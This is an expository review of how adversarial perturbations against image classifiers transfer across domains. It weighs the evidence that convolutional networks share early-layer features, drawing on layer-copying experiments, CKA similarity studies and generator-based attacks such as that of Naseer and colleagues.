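# Cross-domain transfer of adversarial attacks and the role of early-layer features in convolutional networks

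## What it means for an attack to transfer between domains

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image, usually too slight for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give a wrong label. The attacker computes the change from the weights of one neural network, the *surrogate*, but the same change often causes errors in another, the *victim*, whose weights the attacker cannot see. Researchers call this *transfer*. A *domain* is a kind of image together with the labels a network learns to give it. In most experiments, the surrogate and the victim learned the same labels from the same photographs. *Cross-domain transfer* is the harder case where they learned from different domains. For example, changes computed on a surrogate that diagnoses pneumonia in chest X-rays can cause errors in a network that names animals and household objects.

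The common explanation for cross-domain transfer is that convolutional networks, which are built for images, learn much the same simple features in their early layers whatever their training data, so a change that disturbs those features in one network disturbs them in another. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack designed around this idea. It credits the premise to *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) but states it cautiously, saying that intermediate layers "presumably extract general features".

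### What a convolutional network computes

A convolutional network turns pixel values into class probabilities through a stack of layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one with eight layers, trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. It takes a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour values per pixel. The first layer slides 96 small filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across the image in steps of two pixels. At every position, a filter multiplies the pixel values by its learned weights and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. A rectifier then sets negative sums to zero, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and a normalisation step evens out contrast. The result is 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers,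 called *feature maps*, each showing where one pattern occurs in the image.

Layers 2 to 5 process the maps from the layer below in a similar way. Layer 5 outputs 9,216 numbers, which pass through two fully connected layers, where every unit receives every input. A final softmax layer converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

The patterns that units detect grow more complex with depth. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, layer 2 responds to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects. Almost all first layers contain Gabor filters (striped patches that respond to edges at one orientation) and colour blobs. According to Yosinski and colleagues, this is so regular that researchers suspect a software bug when they see anything else. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*,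 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) catalogued the first 1,056 units of that ImageNet network. They found line detectors and tiny curves in its third layer (conv2d2), then circles and triangles (mixed3a), then object boundaries and fur (mixed3b). They were surprised that the same families of units seemed to recur in other models well past the first layer, but they call their categories ad hoc and leave open how far the recurrence goes.

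Yosinski and colleagues call features learned on task A *general* to the extent that they can be used for task B, and *specific* to the extent that they cannot. "Early" and "late" describe only how near a layer is to the input or the output. Zhang and colleagues describe their attack as disrupting "low-level features", but the layer they chose in the VGG-16 network, Maxpool.3, comes after seven of the network's thirteen convolutional layers, so the layer's name is a safer guide than the adjective.

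### How an attacker makes a perturbation

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The same calculus shows how the loss changes with each pixel, and an attacker can follow it uphill. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method:

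$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here *x* is the clean image, *y* its label, *θ* the surrogate's weights and *J* the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction that raises the loss for every pixel value, and the sign function keeps only that direction. The *perturbation budget* ε is the most any pixel value may change. With ε = 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, every value moves up or down by 10, about 4% of the range, and the attacker clips any result outside that scale.

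Such a small change can matter because an image has so many values. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a single weighted sum over *n* inputs whose weights have average size *m*. Changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε*mn*. Random noise is not aligned with the weights, so its expected effect on the sum is zero. If all the weights have equal size and each input changes by plus or minus ε at random, the typical shift is only ε*m*√*n*. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the aligned perturbation shifts the sum about 388 times as far as the noise does.

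Later attacks mostly repeat this step in smaller increments, which makes them stronger against the surrogate but not necessarily against other networks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a ResNet-50 surrogate with a budget of 16. A single step succeeded on 49.2% of images against ResNet-50 and 54.6% against VGG-16. Ten smaller steps succeeded on 99.6% against ResNet-50 but only 36.5% against VGG-16, probably because a long optimisation exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that the victim lacks.

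An attacker with many images to process can train a *perturbation generator*, a separate network that turns any image into an attacked one in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to make the surrogate's activations at one chosen layer on the attacked image differ as much as possible from those on the clean image, then clipped the output to the budget. A simpler option is a *universal perturbation*, one fixed pattern that fools a network on most of the images the attacker adds it to.

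### What can differ between surrogate and victim

The network used to craft an attack and the network being attacked can differ in architecture (the number and arrangement of layers), training images, set of labels, and task. A classifier gives one label per image, a detector draws labelled boxes around objects, and a segmentation network labels every pixel. Using a classifier to craft an attack on a detector is *cross-task transfer*. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists cross-model, cross-dataset and cross-task transfer separately, but its "cross-dataset" category covers both new images with the same set of labels and new images with new labels.

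The networks' starting weights matter too. Developers often *pretrain* a network on a large dataset and then *fine-tune* it by training it further on another task. Two networks can therefore differ in all four ways and still start from the same pretrained weights, in which case their early features match because of those shared weights rather than independent learning.

In the standard transfer test, the surrogate and victim models differ only in architecture. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* that this has probably produced overly optimistic estimates of transfer, since a real attacker may not have the victim's data. To remove the overlap, they grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones and gave 15 to the surrogates and 15 to the victims. In the easier split, each side had some dogs, cats and vehicles of its own; in the harder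 one, the surrogates got all the dogs and the victims all the cats. The two sides share no labels in either split, but all the images are still ordinary photographs from one collection, so they are much more alike than X-rays and photographs are.

"Cross-domain" is also ambiguous because an experiment involves at least three domains: the domain of the images used to build the attack, the domain the surrogate was trained on, and the domain of the attacked images, which is normally the victim's own. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer et al., 2019) uses its generators in two quite different combinations of these domains.

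| Set-up | Images used to build the attack | Surrogate's training | Images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test (Wang and colleagues) | ImageNet-type photographs | ImageNet | ImageNet-type photographs |
| Naseer and colleagues, ImageNet surrogate | Paintings or comics | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Naseer and colleagues, X-ray surrogate | Paintings, comics or X-rays | Chest X-rays | ImageNet |
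| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | ImageNet | Birds, cars, aircraft, digits and others |

In the second row, the surrogate and the victim come from the same domain, and only the generator's training images come from another. Success there is weak evidence on whether networks from different domains share features. With paintings as the training images and a perturbation budget of 10, Naseer and colleagues changed 85.88% of the labels given by an ImageNet VGG-19 when the surrogate was an ImageNet ResNet-152, but 47.12% when it was the X-ray network. The paper's headline figure of about 99% comes from using an ImageNet surrogate.

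### Counting the damage

Naseer and colleagues report three measures. The *fooling rate* is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. *Accuracy after attack* is the share of perturbed images that the victim still labels correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The *increase in error rate* is the error rate on perturbed images minus that on clean ones, which is the same thing as the loss of accuracy. Suppose a victim labels 70 of 100 clean images correctly, and an experimenter adds first random noise and then an attack with the same budget:

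| | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong label | Fooling rate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7 | 4 | 7 | 18% | 67% |
| Attack | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30% | 60% |

The attack changed 30 labels but lowered the victim model's accuracy by only 10 points. The fooling rate includes every changed label, even a change from one wrong label to another, while the drop in accuracy reflects only the correct labels lost minus those gained. *Facial Attributes* (2018) describes such gains, where an imperceptible change can correct a misclassified image.

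Other papers calculate metrics with the same names differently. *SAIPAS* (2025) defines the fooling rate over initially correct images only, which here gives 15 out of 70, or 21%. The success-rate formula of Wang and colleagues counts all perturbed images that receive a wrong label, which gives 40%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) attacks only the images that the victim got right, so accuracy after attack would be 55% under its method. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) counts only examples that already fool the surrogate. Across disjoint label sets, this restriction excludes nothing, because the surrogate lacks the correct label and is therefore always wrong.

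None of these figures measures how wrong the new label is, a shortcoming that *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) points out. A switch between two similar bird species counts as much as a switch from bird to lorry, which makes fooling rates hard to compare between a victim model that classifies 200 bird species and one that classifies ten broad categories. Detectors and segmentation networks need different measures, such as the drop in average precision or in the overlap between predicted and true regions.

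Noise is the necessary baseline because it damages victims without exploiting anything the two networks share. Some images lie so close to a boundary between labels that almost any disturbance changes their label. In the example, noise accounts for 18 of the attack's 30 points, so only the remaining 12 need to be explained by transfer. Baselines can be higher in real experiments. Naseer and colleagues found that Gaussian noise changed between 17% and 24% of labels across three ImageNet victims with a budget of 10, and between 40% and 61% with a budget of 32. In their conclusion, they cite a success rate of about 88% for the generator built on chest X-rays, but that figure comes from the budget of 32, against the victim on which noise alone changed 61% of labels.

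Two perturbations with the same budget ε can differ in overall size. A gradient sign attack changes every pixel by the full ε, whereas noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε has a root-mean-square size of only 0.58ε. Changing every pixel by either +ε or −ε at random is a stricter control because it matches the attack's size.

### Targeted attacks without a common label

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. It needs little adapting when the surrogate has no label for the image, because the attacker can push the image away from whatever the surrogate predicts, or ignore labels and disturb the surrogate's features, as Zhang and colleagues do. A *targeted* attack must produce one chosen label. It normally works by raising the surrogate's probability for that label, which can't be done if the surrogate doesn't have the label.

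Inkawhich and colleagues get around this by using proxy classes. They run ordinary images from the surrogate's classes through the victim and record the labels it assigns. If the victim tends to label ladybirds as spiders, "ladybird" becomes the proxy for "spider". The attacker then computes a perturbation that pushes the surrogate towards "ladybird", and counts a success only when the victim outputs "spider". This method requires a few queries to the victim, which Zhang and colleagues' setting does not allow. It also selects pairs of classes that already look similar to the victim, so success may be due to features of whole animals just as easily as to edges and textures.

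### Three claims inside the early-layer explanation

The explanation holds only if all of the following are true:

1. **Shared features.** Networks trained separately, in different domains, have similar early features.
2. **Common disturbance.** A perturbation made on the surrogate disturbs those features in the victim as well.
3. **Propagation.** The disturbance travels through the victim's later layers and changes its output.

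Researchers can test for shared features without attacking a network by inspecting filters, copying layers from one network into another, as Yosinski and colleagues did, or comparing activations. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) compared activations in 20 convolutional networks from the torchvision software library, using a measure called Centered Kernel Alignment. To calculate it, researchers feed the same images to two networks and choose a layer from each. For each layer, they tabulate how similar the activations are between every pair of images, then score the similarity of the two tables from 0 to 1. Similarity was highest in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again near the output. Part of the early peak is an artefact, because the highest-scoring "layer" is a software wrapper that spreads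 computation over several processors. All 20 networks were image classifiers of the same general kind, so the result is more relevant to different architectures than to different domains.

This kind of similarity does not by itself predict transfer. Klause and Bunzel found no attack whose success tracked network similarity consistently across models. Their test was weak because most of the attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate on every victim, which left little variation to predict, and because the scores covered whole networks instead of early layers alone. Copying layers shows that features are useful to another network, but an attack may still not transfer, because two sets of features can be equally useful even if different pixel changes disturb them.

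Testing for a common disturbance therefore requires measurements inside both networks. An experimenter could use a measure from Inkawhich and colleagues' attack, the distance between a layer's activations on the clean and perturbed images, divided by the size of the clean activations. The experimenter would compute it at specified layers of the surrogate and the victim, both for the attack and for noise of equal size. The noise comparison is also needed here because every change to the pixels passes through the first layer, so any perturbation would move early activations.

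Fooling rates and accuracies measure whether an attack changed the output, but not how the change passed through the network. A large change in an early layer need not carry through to later ones. Zeiler and Fergus found that small shifts and rotations of an image altered their network's first layer dramatically and its top feature layer much less. To trace the route, a test could restore a layer's clean activations only in the feature maps that have a counterpart in the surrogate, leaving the others disturbed. If the explanation is right, most of the victim's errors should disappear. Restoring the whole layer would be uninformative because everything downstream depends on it, so the original label would return in any ordinary feed-forward network.

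## Which layers carry over to a new task: Yosinski et al. and later tests

Papers on cross-domain attacks usually cite one experiment, by Yosinski and colleagues in 2014, for the claim that separately trained networks share early features. The first layer of a network learns general edge and colour filters, while the last layer has to depend on the labels. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to find where between the two features stop being general, and whether the change is sudden, so they built networks by combining layers trained on different tasks.

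### Copying layers between two halves of ImageNet

Yosinski et al. randomly divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. They trained a network on each set, using an architecture modelled on AlexNet, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

They then built new networks for task B by copying the first *n* layers from the network trained on A and giving the remaining layers random weights. They trained these networks on B with the copied layers *frozen*, meaning that their weights could not change. A network with three layers copied from A is called A3B. If A3B labels B's images as accurately as the original B network, the first three layers learned on A are general, at least with respect to B. The team tried every *n* from 1 to 7, copying from A to B and from B to A, over four random splits.

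Cutting a trained network in two may itself reduce accuracy, so a drop would not prove that A's features are unsuited to B. As a control, the team copied the first *n* layers of the B network into a new network, froze them and trained the rest on B. They also made versions of the transfer and control networks, marked with a plus sign, in which the copied layers continued to learn.

| Network (for *n* = 3) | Source of first three layers | Copied layers | What it reveals |
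|---|---|---|---|
| B3B | Task B | Frozen | Harm from cutting the network in two |
| A3B | Task A | Frozen | The same harm, plus any mismatch between the tasks |
| B3B+ | Task B | Fine-tuned | Effect of longer training alone |
| A3B+ | Task A | Fine-tuned | Lasting effect of having learned task A first |

The original networks labelled 62.5% of validation images correctly. Networks with one or two frozen layers from the other task did almost exactly as well. Accuracy dropped slightly with three frozen layers and more with four to seven.

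### Why accuracy falls in the middle layers

Much of that drop occurs even when the task stays the same. Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from a network trained on B into a new network also trained on B. Copying the first one or two layers didn't reduce accuracy, but copying up to layers 3 to 6 did, most of all at 4 and 5. Accuracy was nearly back to its original level at layer 6 and stayed there at layer 7.

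This seems odd at first, because the experimenters had just deleted a set of upper layers that worked well with those frozen features, yet training failed to find it again. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the failure to *fragile co-adaptation*. Neighbouring layers adjust to each other in complicated ways during training, and the upper layer cannot relearn its adjustments once the lower one is frozen. The difficulty fades close to the output, where only one or two layers remain to relearn.

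The drop in the A-to-B networks beyond the control's drop comes from features being specific to A. Lost co-adaptation accounts for most of the total drop at layers 3, 4 and 5, while specificity accounts for most of it at layers 6 and 7, which are fully connected. The fall after layer 3 therefore mostly reflects a training difficulty rather than features becoming specific at that point. The layer-by-layer measurements are also coarse, since each network took nine and a half days to train and there are only a few results per layer.

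Fine-tuning removed the drop. Unexpectedly, networks that started from A's layers and then trained fully on B also outperformed networks trained only on B, by an average of 1.6 percentage points, or 2.1 when at least five layers came from A. Longer training does not explain this, because the gains over the B-to-B networks, which trained for just as long, were still 1.4 and 1.7 points. The effect of the starting weights therefore persisted through 450,000 further training steps.

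### Less similar tasks and random filters

Splitting ImageNet's classes at random makes the two tasks similar. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, for example, and each half gets about six or seven, so both networks need features for cats. For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues put 551 classes of man-made things in one set and 449 classes of natural things in the other. They used ImageNet's category hierarchy to assign most classes and assigned the other 68 by hand, including pizza (man-made) and volcano (natural).

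With seven copied layers, accuracy fell by 25 points, compared with 8 for the random split, and the gap grew with the number of copied layers. Copying seven layers back to the same task had barely reduced accuracy in the random splits, so most of the 25-point drop probably reflects features specific to the original task. Generality in this sense depends on both tasks, so a layer that is general for one pair may not be for another.

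Yosinski et al. also replaced learned filters with frozen random ones. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. Features from a distant task were thus much better than random ones. However, earlier work on smaller networks had found random filters nearly as good as learned ones, and the run with three random layers failed to converge, so other settings might have narrowed the gap.

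### Usable features and shared features

These experiments test whether features learned on task A work for task B, not whether a network trained on B learns similar features. Equal accuracy on B shows that either set of features is sufficient for the task, but the two sets may still differ.

The retrained layers also hide differences. Let the matrix *X* hold a layer's activations, with one row per image, and let the next layer multiply it by weights *W*. For any invertible matrix *M*,

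$$(XM)(M^{-1}W) = XW$$

so a network whose units carry the mixture *XM* can give exactly the same output, provided the next layer's weights change to match. Retraining is free to make that change. Two layers can therefore pass the copying test perfectly although no unit in one resembles any unit in the other.

A more serious gap is that Yosinski and colleagues tested only clean images and ran no attack. In an ordinary photograph, the outline of a dog appears both as a broad change in brightness and as a fine line. One network could rely on the broad change and another on the fine line, and each might still do well with the other's filters. A perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel would disrupt the second network far more than the first. The results are compatible with networks relying on the same cue or on different ones.

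Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018) give one argument for treating the two senses of "general" as linked. In *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, they reasoned that if a representation serves many tasks well, networks trained on any of those tasks should learn it. They called a layer general if networks trained on different tasks learn similar versions of it, and checked this definition against the copying test. Their networks solved Poisson's equation for the electric potential around a charge, with the charge in a different place for each task. They found that the first layer was the most general and later layers were more specific, and the two methods agreed well. But their networks were small and fully connected and took only two coordinates as input, which makes them very different from image classifiers.

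### Copying experiments on newer networks

The decline with depth depends on the network. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, repeated the man-made/natural test with ResNet-50, which is much deeper than the 2014 network. They copied all 49 convolutional layers from the man-made task, and the network kept 92.5% of its original accuracy on the natural classes. The smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less, close to the level of the 2014 network. If accuracy required late layers to specialise, the deeper and more accurate networks should have lost more.

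They also reversed the experiment on ResNet-18, freezing layers from the output end and retraining the early ones. They argue that, by the reasoning of Yosinski et al. (2014), the result would imply that late layers are general and early layers are specific. The objection has some merit because the number of frozen layers increases with depth in the original design. The copy-back control partly addresses this by freezing the same number of layers, but the number of layers from the other task still increases with depth.

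Babaiee and colleagues make a more striking claim about ConvNeXt, which splits each convolution into two steps. A *depthwise* step applies one small spatial filter to each feature map separately, and a *pointwise* step then mixes the maps at each position. When they moved only the depthwise filters from the man-made to the natural task, they saw no loss of accuracy, even at the last layer, and they concluded that deep filters are general.

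Their own checks suggest a more modest interpretation. The baseline accuracy was 86.9%. Shuffling the copied filters at random across layers gave 86.2%, and using only the filters of the first three layers, repeated throughout the network, gave 86.9%. If it hardly matters which filter goes where, the spatial filters probably hold little task-specific information, and the retrained pointwise weights hold most of it. Freezing the pointwise weights instead was inconclusive. A network for food photographs fell from 87.6% to 63.6% even when the frozen weights came from the same task, which again looks like co-adaptation.

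Another of their results shows that filters can be useful on a new task without matching the ones learned there. They trained a small ConvNeXt on each of seven datasets and swapped depthwise filters between the networks. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, filters learned from food photographs gave accuracy 9.5 points higher than filters learned from the pets themselves. In the other direction, pet filters lowered the food network's accuracy by 9.1 points. Swapping identical filters would not have changed accuracy. The size of the source dataset, about 75,000 training images for food and 4,000 for pets, predicted success, and similarity of subject mattered little.

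Inspecting the filters gives more direct evidence of convergence. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, found that the thousands of depthwise filters in such networks are mostly scaled and shifted copies of eight patterns. An earlier count, which the paper cites, sorted over 90% of ConvNeXt's filters into a few groups resembling Gaussian bumps and their derivatives. This is good evidence for shared filters, but it applies to all depths and so doesn't give early layers a special role. It also leaves out the pointwise weights, which combine the filters' outputs.

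### Comparing activations directly

Other research compares two networks' activations on the same images, without copying layers between them. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four AlexNet-type networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The share of units with no match above a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer (conv1), 37% in conv2, 63% in conv3, 92% in conv4 and 75% in conv5.

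That ordering fits the early-layer explanation. But these networks had the same design and learned the same labels from the same images, so 17% is likely a best case for networks from different domains.

Some of the mismatch arises because networks distribute the same computation differently across their units. Li and colleagues could predict a conv1 unit fairly well from a weighted sum of about five units in the other network, and a conv2 unit from two or three. These early layers therefore span similar spaces with different axes. From conv3 upwards the predictions were poor, for reasons they could not identify. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which reviews the later literature, describes a similar pattern across networks trained on similar visual tasks, in which early layers tend to match early layers and late layers tend to match late ones.

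Different axes need not matter to an attacker. If a victim's unit were always the same weighted sum of surrogate units, any change in those units would change the victim's unit according to the same weights. But Li and colleagues fitted the weights on ordinary images, and an adversarial perturbation might well break the relation.

#### Centred kernel alignment

The most common measure today is centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score that Klause and Bunzel used in their comparison of 20 networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into this field. In its linear form,

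$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Here *X* has one row per image and one column per unit of the first layer, *Y* is the same for the second layer, and each column has a mean of zero. The norm ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is therefore, up to a constant, the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other, and the denominator scales the result so that identical layers score 1. Rotating the axes or multiplying all activations by a constant leaves the score unchanged, but a general invertible mixing, which does not affect the copying test, changes it.

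Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten networks with the same ten-layer architecture, trained from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each layer should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another network. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% at best for older methods based on canonical correlation.

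They then compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100 and found that only the early layers were similar. This result bears more directly on the first claim of the early-layer explanation than anything in the 2014 study, because it compares the features each network learned for itself. However, the two domains are close, since both datasets consist of small photographs of everyday things.

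CKA also gives most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose each of two layers varies along two independent directions, the first with ten times the variance of the second. If the networks share the first direction and their second directions are unrelated, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{10^2}{10^2+1^2}\approx 0.99$$

The score is nearly perfect even though half of the directions differ. Kornblith and colleagues found something similar in real networks. The part that two networks shared lay mainly in the directions of largest variance and had far fewer dimensions than the layer. An attacker looks for directions in which a tiny change of pixels has a large effect, and those may well be among the directions to which CKA gives almost no weight.

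#### Problems with the scores

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses another weakness of the standard formula, along with a corrected version. When units outnumber images, the score tends towards 1 even for random, unrelated activations. Early layers are the most prone to this bias because they have so many units. The first layer of an AlexNet-type network outputs 290,400 numbers per image, more than the number of images in most comparisons.

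CKA can also understate how similar two layers are. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, reports that when two layers are otherwise identical, moving the activations of a single image far enough can cut their CKA almost to zero, even though the classes are no harder to separate. The survey also describes a benchmark of more than 20 measures in which none was consistently best.

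For attacks, the most relevant check is whether similar networks react similarly to damaged images. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) includes such a test for networks that differ only in their random seed, using 16 kinds of corruption such as blur, noise and fog. The rank correlation between CKA and the networks' behaviour lay between −0.15 and 0.16, so CKA was almost useless as a predictor. These corruptions are not adversarial, and networks that differ only by seed leave little variation to predict, but the result still does not support inferring shared weaknesses from a high CKA.

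#### Similarity without learning

Early layers might also look alike regardless of training, because they sit close to the pixels and every convolutional network slides small filters across the same image. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) points out that in the ten-layer network of Kornblith and colleagues, the CKA between the trained and untrained first layer was slightly above 0.8. Its own experiments showed that a ResNet's first layer can stay very close to its random starting point even after long training.

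Comparisons with animal vision support the same conclusion. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), an untrained AlexNet-style network matched recordings from macaque primary visual cortex better than any trained version. Training clearly affected the match to higher visual areas.

Architecture and input data do not fully explain why separately trained networks have similar layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 resembled each other much more than they resembled untrained ones. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) describes a version of CKA that corrects for similarity between the input images, and it still matched each layer with its counterpart across five separately trained networks. But some of the similarity in the first layer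 probably comes from the architecture alone. That portion might still help an attack transfer, but the cause would then be the convolutional design rather than the usual explanation, general features that both networks learned. It also shows that layers can be similar without being useful, since random layers worked so badly in the 2014 network.

### Images unlike photographs

Nearly all the evidence so far compares one set of ordinary photographs with another, but the hardest attacks cross to a different kind of image. Huang, Pan and Lei (2019), in *What, Where and How to Transfer in SAR Target Recognition*, applied the copying test to satellite radar, which forms pictures from microwave echoes. They used a different criterion, counting a layer as general only if the network with copied layers beat one trained entirely on the radar images. They concluded that findings from natural photographs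 do not fully apply to radar. Earlier researchers had disagreed about this, and some doubted that even the lowest layers transfer.

*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared networks trained from random weights with networks trained from ImageNet weights, using about 250,000 photographs of the retina and 223,000 chest X-rays. It scored diagnoses by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a network rates a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Pretraining raised ResNet-50's AUC on the retinal photographs only from 96.4% to 96.7%. With just 5,000 training images, the gain was larger, from 92.2% to 94.6%.

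Where pretrained features did help, the benefit came mostly from the bottom of the network. After fine-tuning, the lowest two layers or stages were closer to their pretrained values than random starting weights could account for, and copying the first layer alone gave the largest single reduction in training time. When Raghu and colleagues filled the first layer with Gabor filters generated from a formula, training went just as fast as with the real ImageNet layer. Evidently, that layer helped the medical network only by providing generic edge detectors. However, training speed is an imperfect guide to feature reuse, because random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones also shortened training, though they contain no features.

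With frozen layers, as in the 2014 design, ImageNet features clearly outperformed random ones on retinal images, but their advantage was much smaller on chest X-rays. The co-adaptation problem did not appear, since networks did equally well whether the layers above the frozen ones started from ImageNet weights or random weights. Raghu and colleagues suggest that the higher layers have to change so much for a medical task that training finds good weights from either starting point.

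Their pictures of first-layer filters are the clearest evidence against a universal first layer. A small four-layer network trained from scratch on retinal images did not appear to learn Gabor filters. When the same network started from ImageNet weights, training on retinal images erased some of its Gabor filters. The regularity that Yosinski and colleagues described was specific to natural images.

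ResNet-50 behaved differently, because its first layer hardly changed during training. The similarity between two such layers after training depended largely on their similarity before it, with R² values of 0.75 and 0.84 in two comparisons. The team measured similarity by canonical correlation, which finds the weighted sums of units in each layer that agree best and scores that agreement. At the first layer (conv1), two ResNet-50 networks trained on retinal images from different random weights scored 0.647, and two that started from the same ImageNet weights scored 0.865. The networks within each pair had learned the same task from the same images, so a good part of their first-layer agreement came from a common starting point rather than the data.

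## How much damage attacks do across domains

Copying layers and comparing activations can show that two networks share features. Measuring how much accuracy a victim network loses when an attacker disrupts those features requires attacks that cross domains. Most of these attacks use a perturbation generator, and they differ mainly in whether the generator learns to disrupt the surrogate's final output or its internal features. If attacks transfer between domains because the networks share features, a generator trained to disrupt internal features should lose less of its effectiveness in a new domain than one trained to disrupt the final output.

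### Training a generator against the surrogate's output

Naseer and colleagues, in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, train their perturbation generator in repeated steps, each with four parts:

1. The generator alters a batch of images, with no limit on the size of the changes.
2. A clipping operation brings every pixel value back to within ε of the original.
3. The surrogate, whose weights stay fixed, scores both the clean and the clipped images.
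4. A loss compares the two sets of scores, and its gradient updates the generator.

The clipping operation is

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(\min(x+\epsilon,\ \max(G(x),\ x-\epsilon))\big)$$

where *G*(*x*) is the generator's raw output. With ε = 10, a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere between 90 and 110. If the generator outputs 180, the result is 110, and if it outputs 104, the result is 104. The outer clip keeps values on the scale of 0 to 255.

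An ordinary attack would maximise the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the surrogate gives to the image's class. Naseer and colleagues subtract the surrogate's scores on the clean image first, which gives their *relativistic* loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\,a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{\,a'_k - a_k}}$$

Here *a*ₖ and *a*′ₖ are the surrogate's raw scores for class *k* on the clean and perturbed image, and *y* is the image's class. The training images don't need labels, because the surrogate's prediction can serve as *y*.

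Suppose a surrogate with three classes gives a clean image the scores 5, 1 and 0, and the perturbation changes these to 3, 3 and 0. The ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the new scores and equals 0.72, while the relativistic loss depends on the changes in the scores (−2, +2 and 0) and equals 4.14. The relativistic loss also has a larger gradient with respect to the correct class's score (0.98 instead of 0.51 in magnitude), so the generator gets a stronger training signal from the same image.

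Naseer and colleagues argue that a relativistic loss, which is based on changes in the network's output, teaches the generator a pattern that doesn't depend on the kind of image it trained on. They trained generators on paintings against an ImageNet ResNet-152 and tested them on four other ImageNet networks. The relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on each network by 7 to 9 percentage points, such as from 79.0% to 85.9% on VGG-19. But all four networks were trained on ImageNet, as the ResNet-152 was, so this tests transfer between architectures.

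In a more relevant test, reported in the paper's supplement, the team split ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes and trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks from scratch on each, so networks trained on different sets shared no labels or starting weights. The relativistic loss again transferred better to the unseen classes than the ordinary loss, but the supplement gives this result only as a graph. The test compares two losses, and a comparison between victims that share the surrogate's labels and victims that don't would be more useful here. Both sets also consist of ordinary photographs, as in the experiment by Yosinski and colleagues.

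### Where the figure of 99% comes from

The abstract reports success rates of up to about 99% for attacks learned on paintings, cartoons or medical images. The table shows fooling rates on ImageNet photographs at a budget of 10. The columns show which images the generator trained on. "Own images" are photographs for the ImageNet surrogate and X-rays for the X-ray surrogate.

| Surrogate | ImageNet victim | Paintings | Comics | Own images | Gaussian noise |
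|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 23.6% |
| ImageNet VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 47.9% | 58.2% | 52.6% | – |
| X-ray DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | 47.1% | 48.5% | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| X-ray DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 31.5% | 33.7% | 22.0% | 18.1% |
| X-ray DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 | 29.0% | 31.8% | 20.5% | 17.1% |

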